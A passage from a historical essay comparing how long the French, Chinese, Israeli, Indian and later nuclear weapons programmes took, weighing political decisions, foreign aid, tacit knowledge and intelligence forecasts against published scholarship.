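Bercegol concludes that the governments of the Fourth Republic took the main decisions on the French bomb between 1950 and 1958, the year the republic fell. Historians used to give most of the credit to Charles de Gaulle, who confirmed the project after returning to power in 1958 and was president when France tested its bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. Prime Minister Félix Gaillard had already ordered the test in April 1958, before de Gaulle's return. Bercegol adds that the Gaullists wanted the bomb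 to be the general's achievement, while the non-communist left preferred people to forget that it had helped to start the project.

Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, finds that competition with allies mattered more in France's decision to build a bomb than any threat from an enemy. The decision became clearer after the Suez crisis of 1956, he finds, when American pressure forced Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt. This helps explain why the decision took so long. France was already under American protection, and its leaders became convinced that this was not enough only after a series of disappointments.

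The length of the French project depends heavily on which of these dates is taken as the start. It took more than seven years from parliament's vote in 1952, but only 22 months from Gaillard's order, because most of the work was already finished when he gave it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Proliferation Today* (2014) places France's decision to speed up in the late 1950s, which fits the growth in staff but does not account for Marcoule. The end of 1954 seems the most reasonable starting date, because the government first set up an organisation to make weapons then.

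Using that date for France and January 1947 for Britain separates the years before each decision from the years of work that followed. The figures are calculated from the dates above and rounded.

| State | Catch-up lag (years) | Before the decision | Project duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 4.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Britain | 7.2 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| France | 14.6 | 9.4 | 5.1 |

France tested its first bomb 7.4 years after Britain, although its project was slightly shorter. On these dates, the whole gap comes from France deciding to build a bomb eight years later. The gap between Britain and the Soviet Union is more evenly split, since Britain decided about a year and a half later and then worked nearly two years longer.

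Counting from Mendès France's decision probably makes the French project look faster than it was. By then France already had trained staff, its own uranium and a production reactor under construction. Britain had only some of the staff when it made its own decision in January 1947.

For the same reason, an earlier decision would have saved France less than the full nine years. The first reactor at Marcoule took about three years to build. If the government had ordered a production reactor as soon as the experimental one was running in 1948, that reactor might have started operating in late 1951 or 1952. Britain took two years to get from its first production reactor to a test, and France took four. A French test between 1954 and 1956 would have been realistic, so the late decision delayed the French bomb by perhaps four to six years. That is longer than any plausible estimate of the time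 that spies saved the Soviet Union.

### Whether skill or resources slowed the followers

Every state that followed the United States started with more information than the Americans had in 1942, but none seems to have finished faster. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union took four, Britain and France more than five, and China about nine. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this is because much of what bomb designers know is tacit. Someone with a document can copy what it says but has to learn the skill behind it from scratch, which may take as long as it did the first time.

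Besides the dates, MacKenzie's chapter on the subject, written with Graham Spinardi, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. Most of them insisted that written knowledge and computer models were not enough, though some were also arguing against a ban on nuclear tests at the time, which gave them a reason to say so. The history of Los Alamos also supports this view. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries, because the physicists thought the bomb would be fairly easy to build once they had the material. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the American bomb but ended up repeating much of the original work.

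The obvious objection is that Britain and France had fewer resources than the United States. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a bomb project needs besides fissile material, including money, many kinds of specialists, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. The Manhattan Project had up to 130,000 employees and the support of the world's strongest economy, and it was racing to finish during a war. Britain and France had nothing comparable, so they would have been slow even if every skill could be learned from a book.

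MacKenzie and Spinardi accept much of this. They acknowledge that nearly every project had to produce fissile material as well as design a weapon, and that urgency, money, equipment and existing skills also affect the time. They therefore accept that the record can't show how long the design alone takes.

Comparing Britain with the Soviet Union helps to separate the effect of tacit knowledge from that of resources and priority. If skills from Los Alamos had mainly determined how fast a country built a bomb, Britain should have been much faster, because its designers had worked there and no Soviet designer had. Yet the Soviet project took less time, with a stolen description of the bomb, far more labour and a dictator's full attention. Resources and priority therefore seem to have mattered more than experience in weapon design. The comparison does not show how much skill in running reactors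 and chemical plants mattered, because neither country had it at the start. The two explanations also overlap, since a shortage of trained people is partly a shortage of tacit knowledge.

The second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, comes closer to a fair test of the importance of tacit knowledge. It opened in September 1952 with American money, American fissile material and access to the documents from Los Alamos, but few of its staff had designed a bomb. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and it did not have a success until March 1955. These failures are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they appear, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, and new designs can fail even when experienced people make them. The foreign programmes were more cautious, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the first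 tests in those programmes all seem to have worked, which counts against a strong version of the argument for tacit knowledge.

The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear explosion. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. France took eight. The shorter times are hard to explain if tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, and MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that it matters less for this second step. The faster countries also already had plants, laboratories and trained staff by then, so knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible may have saved them time straight away.

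## China, 1955–1964

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, less than five years after France. China was much poorer than France and had little industry, and the Soviet Union, its only important foreign helper, withdrew its support four years before the test. But by then the Soviet Union had given China more help than any government gave Britain or France after the war, including teachers, plants and part of a bomb design.

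### The decision and the Soviet agreements

Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communists, called the atomic bomb a paper tiger in 1946. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reports that his party's secret service nevertheless began recruiting Chinese nuclear scientists abroad soon afterwards. In October 1954 Mao asked Nikita Khrushchev, who was visiting Beijing, for help with nuclear weapons. The request surprised Khrushchev. He was still competing with rivals to succeed Stalin and wanted Mao's support, but he offered only a small research reactor. He advised Mao to spend the money on the economy, since Soviet bombs already protected China.

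The Chinese party leadership approved a weapons programme on 15 January 1955, after geologists had made progress in finding uranium. Counted from that decision, the project took nine years and nine months, much longer than the British or French one. China's first test came 19.3 years after the first American test. About half of that time passed before the 1955 decision, and the Communists governed the country for only about five years of that earlier period.

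Few members of the government knew much about atomic energy. At a meeting two weeks after the decision, the premier, Zhou Enlai, asked his minister of higher education whether he understood it. The minister said he didn't, and Zhou told him to sit in on a course.

The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, counts six Soviet-Chinese nuclear agreements between 1955 and 1958. The first ones covered uranium prospecting and research equipment, and one in August 1956 covered building a nuclear industry. In the October 1957 agreement, the Soviet Union went much further and promised a sample atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and help with a test site.

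Shen and Xia think Khrushchev was repaying Mao for quickly taking his side when rivals tried to remove him in June 1957. The timing fits, but they infer the motive and have no document that states it. Soviet nuclear officials had their own reasons to help. *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (Ichikawa 2019) describes a letter of April 1954 in which Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, and his minister proposed giving China a reactor and other research equipment. They wanted to match American aid to western Europe. They also seem to have wanted contact with Chinese physicists who had trained in the West, because the Cold War had cut Soviet scientists off from Western colleagues. So the officials already favoured nuclear aid before 1957, and Khrushchev's political troubles probably explain why it came to include a bomb.

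### What the aid consisted of

In May 1957 the Soviet Union sent Evgenii Vorobyev, a close aide of Kurchatov, to Beijing to train Chinese specialists. The main physics institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when he arrived, and Shen and Xia write that it had 6,000 when he left in November 1959. Most of the newcomers must have been technicians, students and other staff, because a physics degree took four or five years and Zhou had hoped in 1955 for 300 to 500 specialists. Other Chinese physicists worked at the international institute in Dubna, near Moscow, and about 260 engineers learned to design nuclear plants.

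Estimates of how many Soviet specialists worked on the Chinese programme range from 640, in Russian sources, to more than 1,000, in the recollection of a former Chinese vice-minister. At least 233 of them helped design and build plants.

The research reactor started up in June 1958. It was far too small to produce the material for a bomb, but Chinese staff used it to learn how to run a reactor. The Soviet Union also supplied machines for a large enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in north-western China, which affected the date of the bomb much more.

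The Chinese learned about weapon design mainly from lectures. In June 1958 Evgenii Negin and other specialists from the Soviet weapons laboratory at Sarov came to China for about six weeks. They had orders to discuss only a Soviet bomb from 1951, and each could describe only the part he had been responsible for. Soviet leaders had turned down a proposal to share a newer design. Being limited to the older design probably did China little harm, since it needed only one design that worked.

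### The refusal and the withdrawal

In August 1958, without consulting Moscow, China began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The Soviet Union had to promise publicly to defend China, and Khrushchev feared that Mao would draw the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. China and the Soviet Union then quarrelled over an unexploded American missile that had fallen in China. The Chinese kept it for months, then handed it over without the part that most interested the Soviets.

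The promised sample bomb never left the Soviet Union. Soviet officials first asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for it, then objected that the storeroom was not secure enough. By one account, the bomb and its papers sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year.

On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing that it was suspending the delivery, because news of it could wreck the talks with Britain and the United States on banning nuclear tests. It added that China would need at least two more years to produce fissile material and would have no use for the full design data until then. This was a convenient excuse, but fissile material production did set the pace of the program. Studying a sample bomb delivered in 1959 would have given the designers an earlier start, but they would still have had to wait years for the material to build their own.

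Withdrawing the specialists did more damage, because many were working on the plants. Five who were installing equipment at Lanzhou left on 8 July 1960, and the last Soviet nuclear specialists had left China by 23 August. The specialists took important blueprints, though some left documents for their Chinese colleagues. The Soviet Union had agreed to help with 30 nuclear facilities. By September 1960, nine were complete, and another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

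The table shows how far the main parts of the project had got. Its information on the production plants comes from Ichikawa, and most of the rest comes from Shen and Xia.

| Part of the project | State when the Soviets left | Left for the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor | Running since 1958 | Nothing essential |
| Enrichment plant at Lanzhou | Main structure basically complete, most equipment there | Finishing the installation and starting production |
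| Plant for reactor fuel | Unfinished | Design, equipment and production methods |
| Plutonium production reactor | Foundations only | Nearly everything |
| Plant to separate plutonium | Not yet decided on | Everything |
| Bomb | Lectures on a 1951 Soviet design | A full design, the parts and the test |

Ichikawa suggests that this uneven progress helps explain why China made its first bomb from enriched uranium. The Soviet Union, Britain and France had all used plutonium for theirs.

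### Finishing without the Soviets

In July 1959 Zhou told the ministry in charge of the project that China would start again from the beginning and planned to take eight years. He also told it to cut some of its programmes and concentrate on the most urgent problems. The ministry aimed to have bombs in stock by 1967. The government named the first bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal.

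The leadership did not slow the project down, although China was then entering a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In July 1961 it ordered other ministries to give up senior scientists, engineers and managers, a coal-mining team, two technical schools and several equipment factories. It also reserved a hospital for the project's staff and gave the project's freight the status of military transport. The order transferred only a few hundred named posts, but the leadership had already assigned the project about 10,000 graduates, officials and workers in 1956.

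China's effort was smaller than Stalin's, but similar. Nearly everything was scarce, and the government gave the bomb project priority over other projects for supplies. The famine may still have slowed the work, since even a favoured plant depends on ordinary factories and railways.

China also had a small group of physicists who had trained abroad. Qian Sanqiang, who led nuclear research in Beijing, had worked in Paris for over a decade with Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Others had studied under leading European theorists such as Max Born. In 1954 Kurchatov judged that Chinese nuclear physics was at a low level but that several of the physicists were very good. Many of the physicists were working as deans and administrators, and in 1955 Zhou wanted them sent back to research. They probably mattered most to bomb design, where the Soviets helped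 least. For the plants, China relied more on engineers who had learned from the Soviet specialists.

Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who had negotiated the 1957 agreement, oversaw the weapons work. *China Builds the Bomb*, a 1988 history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, credits him with much of the project's success. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, by Hymans, retells their argument that Nie put professional skill ahead of political loyalty, which was unusual in Mao's China, and saw himself as a servant of the experts, and that his scientists responded with great commitment.

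Hymans believes that respect for experts explains much of the difference between fast and slow projects. He points out that China tested its first bomb three years ahead of its 1967 target. He argues that a merely competent manager would have met the target, and so would not have had a bomb when Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. That campaign sent many scientists to work on farms, and Hymans thinks that in that case China would probably still have had no bomb ten years later.

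Beating the target by three years is weak evidence of Nie's brilliance. Chinese planners set the target just after the Soviet refusal, when they had good reason to be cautious, and it was for a stock of bombs, which normally comes some time after a first test. China was late by its earlier plans. In March 1957 the ministry had expected a small but complete nuclear industry before 1962, and the Soviet agreement of September 1958 had set 1959 or 1960 for finishing the facilities.

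Hymans's second step is also doubtful. China exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1967, a year into the Cultural Revolution, so its leaders could protect weapons scientists when they wanted to. They might have been less protective of a project that had not yet produced anything, and the nuclear submarine project suffered badly in those years. Nie's protection of his experts still seems important, because the bomb project needed them most after 1960, when there was nobody else to ask. It may have prevented a serious delay, but it is hard to estimate how many years it saved.

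### How much time the aid saved

Chinese and Soviet accounts of the aid disagree, and each tends to credit its own side. The official Chinese history describes Soviet help as inadequate and the bomb as China's own work. Negin and a co-author wrote that the Soviet mission had done almost everything by the time it left, though they admitted the Chinese still had some mysteries to solve. Ichikawa thinks Kurchatov's letters count against the Chinese version. The letters are good evidence that Soviet officials wanted to help, but the state of the plants in 1960 is better evidence of how much help they gave.

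The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* disputes a Soviet claim that the aid saved China fifteen years. It cites Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, two scholars at a Chinese military university, who found that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets pulled out. The article concludes that China did not depend on Soviet aid. That doesn't follow, because China was on course partly thanks to the Lanzhou plant and the people the Soviets had trained. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested in 1964 without the agreements, but they don't estimate how much later the test would have come.

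Soviet aid probably saved China roughly five to ten years. Even with a mostly built enrichment plant, China needed four more years to test a bomb. The Soviet Union, with far more industry and many more physicists, took about five years after 1945 to produce highly enriched uranium for weapons. Without aid, China would have had to train its engineers first and then design and equip such a plant, or choose plutonium and build a reactor and a separation plant. It seems unlikely that it could have tested a bomb before about 1970. The aid would have saved fifteen years only if the project had suffered a further setback, such as disruption by the Cultural Revolution before it had a bomb.

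China lost much less time because of the withdrawal. The Soviet letter of 1959 implied that China could have fissile material in mid-1961 at the earliest. If the specialists had stayed and everything had gone well, China could realistically have tested a bomb in 1962 or 1963, one or two years earlier than it did. But the famine could have caused some of that delay anyway. Shen and Xia also suggest that the break may have strengthened Mao's determination. In July 1960 he said that if Khrushchev had handed over advanced technology, the debt would have been hard to repay.

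China could finish the bomb alone because the Soviets did not withdraw until 1960, when the Chinese had enough plants and trained people to work out the rest. A withdrawal in 1957 would have stopped the project before it had either.

### What American intelligence expected

In April 1962, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962) forecast that the first Chinese test would probably come after 1963, perhaps by several years. It also noted a suspected enrichment plant at Lanzhou that seemed unfinished. In July 1963, the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963) predicted that a normal number of difficulties would delay the test to late 1964 or 1965. In April 1964, according to Outlook India, American analysts told President Lyndon Johnson that China could test at any time but would most probably do so by the end of that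 year or the next.

These dates were much more accurate than the forecasts of the first Soviet bomb, but the analysts were wrong about the bomb's fissile material. In *The Chinese Test*, a State Department intelligence paper written shortly after the explosion, Hughes admitted that they had expected plutonium. They had been confident that China had no plant able to produce enriched uranium for weapons. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* later confirmed that the bomb had used uranium-235.

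The 1963 forecast was therefore based on the wrong part of the project. The analysts had calculated from the start of a plutonium reactor, which they thought might have been running by early 1962. The Chinese production reactor was probably nowhere near ready, since it had been little more than foundations when the Soviets left in 1960. Its delays did not hold up the bomb, which depended on uranium from Lanzhou. The forecast was nearly right because the plutonium schedule the analysts had assumed happened to end at about the same time as the actual uranium schedule.

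The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) records that in August 1964 American agencies were studying a probable Chinese test site where construction was well advanced. According to the National Security Archive, Allen Whiting, a State Department analyst, then predicted a test on 1 October. The test took place on 16 October, but the Chinese had not yet settled the date when Whiting made his prediction. On 21 September Zhou was still asking Mao whether to test that autumn, wait until the following spring or postpone for strategic reasons.

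## Open literature, civil reactors and the Israeli and Indian bombs, 1955–1974

While China was getting help from one ally under secret agreements, countries that promised to use nuclear energy peacefully could get a good deal of help openly. President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 that governments share civil nuclear technology. The American programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, offered other countries small research reactors, fuel and training. The United Nations held large scientific conferences on atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955 and in 1958, where governments released papers on reactors and on the chemistry of separating plutonium from used fuel. Much of this information had been secret until then.

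The Geneva papers made it easier to produce fissile material, which is the slow part of a bomb project. They included some of the engineering that the Smyth Report had left out in 1945, but nothing on weapon design, the part people usually worry about. A country that used them still had to build the plants and learn to run them.

Training scientists abroad helped. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, finds that almost every state that built a bomb sent some of its first nuclear scientists abroad, often officially for an energy programme, and then brought them home. She adds that these states almost never recruited foreigners for any important part of the work. That seems too strong, given Nikolaus Riehl's work on Soviet uranium and French engineers' work in Israel.

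### A bomb design from the library

By the early 1960s American officials worried about the "Nth country", their name for whichever state might build a bomb next. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing whether a few capable physicists could design a credible weapon using only unclassified information. The National Security Archive has published the records that the government has released on this Nth Country Experiment.

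The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics and were unfamiliar with bomb design. Robert Selden, another new physicist, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular job at the laboratory in 1966. The physicists had to avoid all contact with classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them they were on the right track. When they wanted to know how an experiment would turn out, they described it on paper. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), experienced bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back.

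The laboratory had planned on one year. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. The laboratory then sent Dobson and Selden around the government to give secret briefings. After the last one, James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, finally gave them his opinion that their bomb, which nobody had built, would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

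Nautilus concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a bomb. Frank was more careful when someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it. He suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had the laboratory's computers, and getting correct answers to every experiment they proposed must have spared them some failures. Their report also lists possible leaks of secrets at the laboratory, but the government has blacked out what they were.

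But they could also have finished sooner. They wrote that a simpler type of bomb would have taken much less time, and that they chose the harder type partly because it was the more appealing problem. Two reviewers at the time, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real Nth country's government might care more about quick results. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Gizmodo that any modern desktop computer would far outperform the machines they used.

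So a small, very able team could design a bomb on paper in about three years by the mid-1960s. This is weaker evidence about the 1940s, because the physicists relied on a large literature published after 1945. The design work also didn't include making the parts, which the British team found difficult even though several of its members had worked at Los Alamos.

The experiment doesn't show how long it takes to obtain fissile material, because the physicists assumed that their imaginary country had it. According to an appendix to their report, plutonium would be the weapon's major expense. A reactor and its associated plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Two real projects from the same years show how long it took to obtain the material.

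### Dimona

Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, ordered a secret study in 1955 of whether the country could build what it needed to make nuclear explosives. He assigned it to Shimon Peres, the young director general of the defence ministry. Ernst David Bergmann, who chaired the atomic energy commission, wanted Israel to rely on itself. According to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), Peres thought Israel lacked the resources to redevelop technology that already existed elsewhere, and he looked for a foreign supplier who would sell everything at once.

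Israel was the second country to sign an Atoms for Peace agreement, in July 1955. A year later Bergmann asked the Americans for a larger reactor. They replied that it could make plutonium and would require much stricter controls, so Israel dropped the request and settled for a small American research reactor, which started up in June 1960. By then its main purpose was to distract the Americans from another, larger reactor.

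Israel's bigger reactor came from France. In September 1956 the French atomic energy commission agreed in principle to sell Israel a modest research reactor, without a plant for separating plutonium. The Suez campaign, which Israel, France and Britain fought together that autumn, made the French government far more willing to help. After another year of negotiation, Peres signed an agreement in October 1957 for technical help and a much larger reactor, similar to the first one at Marcoule. In 1959 Norway sold Israel the heavy water that the reactor needed, after Israel promised to use it for peaceful purposes.

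According to Cohen and Burr's *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (2025), the agreement also covered an underground, French-designed plant at Dimona, in the Negev desert, for separating plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Very few people on either side knew about this part of the agreement. French officials publicly acknowledged their help with the plant in 1986, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The Atomic Heritage Foundation repeats a claim that as many as 2,500 French people were living at Dimona by the end of the 1950s.

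Even with all this help, Israel took about nine years from the agreement to start producing plutonium for weapons. The reactor began operating in 1963 or 1964, Israel finished the separation plant by 1965, and production started in 1966. In December 1960, just after discovering the site, American analysts predicted that Israel would have plutonium for weapons in 1963 or 1964, and possibly as early as 1962. Their main estimate was two or three years too early, whereas earlier American predictions about the Soviet Union had been too late.

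Secrecy probably mattered more to the schedule than any single piece of equipment. Cohen and Burr argue that if Washington had discovered the project a year or two earlier, it might have pressed France and Norway into ending the project. American scientists inspected Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969 and never found the separation plant. The 1965 team warned that Israel could install one within 12 to 18 months, but the plant was already finished.

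### Whether Israel had a bomb in 1967

The historian Avner Cohen, in *Crossing the Threshold*, writes that Israel's weapon designers were finishing their work at about the same time as the plutonium plant, and that Israel could have tested a bomb in the second half of 1966. If so, design work limited the schedule about as much as plutonium production did, and any French help with the design might have saved time too. Such help is much less well documented than French help with the plants.

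Levi Eshkol, who had succeeded Ben-Gurion, ruled out a test. He had promised the United States that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and he and his generals feared that Egypt would bomb Dimona. According to Cohen, Eshkol had not decided whether Israel should have nuclear weapons at all.

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai peninsula, and war looked likely. Israeli teams worked day and night to assemble two or three improvised devices from the parts they had. They also drew up a plan to explode one at an uninhabited site as a last warning. According to Cohen, the project's leaders seem to have done this without an order from above, because they found it unthinkable to do nothing.

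Israel has never confirmed any of this, so the evidence is mostly the memories of people who took part. In testimony that the Wilson Center released in 2017, General Yitzhak Yaakov described a crash effort to assemble the first device. Elie Geisler, a former atomic official, has since said that he guarded a plutonium core during the war, according to The Times of Israel's *'I'd stand in this small room, stare at the object with awe'*. The two accounts support each other, though both appeared decades after the events.

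In early March 1967, American diplomats passed on a report from Israeli sources that Israel could assemble weapons within six to eight weeks. The State Department's intelligence chief doubted the report, but the devices existed less than three months later.

An article in The Jerusalem Post objects that the idea of a demonstration lasted about 24 hours and never became feasible. That casts more doubt on the plan than on the devices. Cohen's own statements give a better reason for doubt. He calls the devices "operational" in one place, but in The Jerusalem Post's *Was the Six Day War fought in part over Israel’s nuclear program?* he says that the Israelis "almost had something, but didn't have it yet". Israel probably had something in June 1967 that would have exploded, but not a weapon that its army could have relied on in its plans. If so, the project took nearly ten years from the French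 agreement, or about twelve from Ben-Gurion's study. Politics delayed it by perhaps half a year at the end and prevented the test.

### India's foreign reactor and its own plant

India's nuclear programme began earlier and mostly in public. Its founder, Homi Bhabha, had earned a physics doctorate at Cambridge and was in India when war broke out in 1939. In June 1945, six weeks before the first American test, he founded a research institute with money from a trust of the Tata family, industrialists to whom he was related. The institute started in Bangalore, where he was working, and moved to Bombay that December. Many of India's other leading scientists had also studied at European universities.

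Sarkar (2022), in *Ploughshares and Swords*, shows that Bhabha and his colleagues deliberately bought from many foreign governments and companies, and chose technology that could serve both civil and military purposes. This left them free to pursue either purpose, and meant that no single supplier could cut India off as the Soviet Union had cut off China in 1960.

India's most important purchase for the bomb was a research reactor that Canada agreed to supply in 1955. The United States agreed the following year to provide heavy water for it, and the reactor started up at Trombay, near Bombay, in July 1960. It later made most of the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion. Indian physicists and engineers also trained at Chalk River, the Canadian laboratory that housed the reactor on which India's was modelled.

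Canada and the United States both attached conditions. The Canadian agreement, as quoted by Abraham and Ramana, required India to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only", but it included hardly any checks. The National Security Archive notes that India insisted on being free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions.

India itself built the plant that separated the plutonium, and no foreign government had a say in the plant's purpose. The government approved the plant in 1958, construction began in 1961, and it was ready in mid-1964. Indian engineers worked from published chemistry, and an American company helped with the design, so the plant was domestic only in that India built, owned and ran it.

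### Ten years of hesitation

According to The Hindu, State Department analysts judged in May 1964 that India could begin developing nuclear weapons, but they saw no sign that it had done so. Five months later China, which had beaten India in a border war in 1962, tested its first bomb. India did not test one until 18 May 1974.

Historians give several largely compatible reasons for India's wait. *Nuclear Weapons*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of George Perkovich's history of the Indian bomb, lists the wish to stand morally above the nuclear powers, a reluctance to involve the army, and economic constraints. Kennedy argues in *India's Nuclear Odyssey* that India had implicit support from both superpowers against China, which made a bomb less urgent. Bhabha's death in an air crash in January 1966 also contributed, because he had pushed for a nuclear explosive and his successor,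 Vikram Sarabhai, opposed one.

Joshi adds in *Waiting for the Bomb* that India's leaders were not confident of the country's nuclear capabilities and did not support a crash programme. He rejects a claim that the government decided on a full weapons programme in 1968. The claim rests on a note found in the papers of one of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's advisers, and Joshi thinks the note was probably part of someone else's book manuscript.

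India may still have been making some preparations. According to Firstpost, Canadian inspectors at Trombay were unnerved in June 1968 by data suggesting that India was heading towards a nuclear device. In October 1970 Washington warned India that the United States could not tell a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test, and the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned against using Canadian plutonium for any explosive.

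The decision came soon afterwards. Burr, in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, follows Perkovich's reconstruction, which Perkovich called conjecture. On this account, the Indian government had come to accept the idea by late 1971, concentrated work on the components began in spring 1972, and Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations that September.

In 1972, American intelligence thought India could produce a device within a few days to a year of deciding to. Some Canadian officials that year also said no more than a year, although the head of Canada's atomic energy agency thought a test would take three to four years. India took about two years from the start of concentrated work, so either it did not hurry or most outsiders had underestimated the remaining work.

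A rough way to separate the two kinds of delay is to suppose that the government had decided in mid-1964, as soon as the separation plant was ready. The designers would have had less experience than in 1972, and the plant needed time to produce enough plutonium, so the work might have taken three or four years instead of two. India would then have tested in 1967 or 1968. Its boast in 1966 that it could make weapons within eighteen months suggests about the same date, as does the Livermore experiment, in which the design took three years.

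By this estimate, politics accounts for six or seven of the ten years between the separation plant and the test. But if Joshi is right, the politicians hesitated partly because they doubted what the engineers could do, so the political and technical delays can't be fully separated.

### How far the two cases can be compared

Israel received sensitive nuclear assistance, meaning foreign help with making fissile material or designing a weapon. India received civil aid and did that work largely on its own. Israel had a bomb seven years before India, but the dates do not support attributing that whole gap to French help.

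| Step | Israel | India |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for the reactor | October 1957 | 1955 |
| Reactor running | 1963 or 1964 | July 1960 |
| Separation plant finished | by 1965 | mid-1964 |
| First device | assembled May 1967 | tested May 1974 |

India took about nine years to go from its reactor agreement to a finished separation plant. Israel took seven or eight, but India finished its plant first because it had started earlier. Nearly all of the gap between the two countries' first bombs arose after that, while the Indian government was deciding whether to build one.

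French help could still have helped Israel a great deal. Israel had about two million people, and the Americans would sell it the kind of reactor it wanted only with strict inspections. Without France, it would have had to follow Bergmann's advice and build the reactor and the separation plant alone, which could easily have taken another decade or failed. India had many more scientists and a willing supplier. The same assistance would probably have saved it much less time, since the separation plant did not hold up its bomb.

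The labels also exaggerate the difference. Canada sold India a civil reactor, but it was good at making plutonium and Canada barely checked what happened to the fuel, so India got half of what France sold Israel. If Canada had insisted on the controls that the Americans demanded of Israel in 1956, India would have had to break them openly or build its own reactor first.

The Israeli and Indian cases show that a civil reactor could complete a large share of the slowest task if the supplier was lax about inspections. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India immediately after the 1974 test, ten years after India had finished the plant that extracted bomb material from the fuel of the reactor Canada had supplied. The two countries differed too much in size, secrecy and urgency to show how many years sensitive assistance usually saves.

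## Why projects begun after 1970 took longer or failed

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans found that most projects begun after 1970 failed, and that the successful ones took longer on average than the earlier ones had. This happened even though by 1970 a government that wanted a bomb could draw on twenty-five years of published research, and many governments already had a research reactor from abroad. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling had predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have no great difficulty producing nuclear bombs.

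### Hymans's seventeen projects

Hymans counts dedicated projects, meaning those whose government had decided to build a bomb rather than just explore the idea. For failed projects, he counts the years from that decision until the government gave up. The table lists the durations from his 2012 book.

| State | Start | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | Bomb |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | Bomb |
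| Britain | 1946 | 6 | Bomb |
| France | 1954 | 6 | Bomb |
| China | 1955 | 9 | Bomb |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | Bomb |
| India | 1964 | 10 | Bomb |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Bomb |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Bomb |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Bomb |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned |
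| Iran | 1985 | 26 | Open |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned |

All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, taking 7.6 years on average. Of the ten begun later, three had succeeded by the time Hymans wrote, and those three took 17.3 years on average.

Several end dates are open to dispute. Israel assembled its first devices in 1967, six years before Hymans's date. Some scholars think Pakistan had a usable bomb by the mid-1980s, while others date its first bomb to its 1998 tests. Hymans considers North Korea's 2006 test a failure, so he uses its second test, in 2009. The next table shows how the means change with other dates.

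| End dates | Mean, begun before 1970 | Mean, begun from 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Hymans's own | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Israel in 1967 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Pakistan in 1985 | 7.6 | 15.7 |
| Pakistan in 1998 | 7.6 | 20.0 |
| North Korea in 2006 | 7.6 | 16.3 |
| Pakistan in 1985 and North Korea in 2006 | 7.6 | 14.7 |

Even using the dates that make them look shortest, the later successful projects took about twice as long on average as the earlier ones. But three successes are weak evidence, especially when their durations vary so much. South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Without North Korea the later mean would be 11.5 years, and without South Africa it would be 23.5. If the ten successful durations were assigned to countries at random, the last three would have a mean this high about one time in fifteen.

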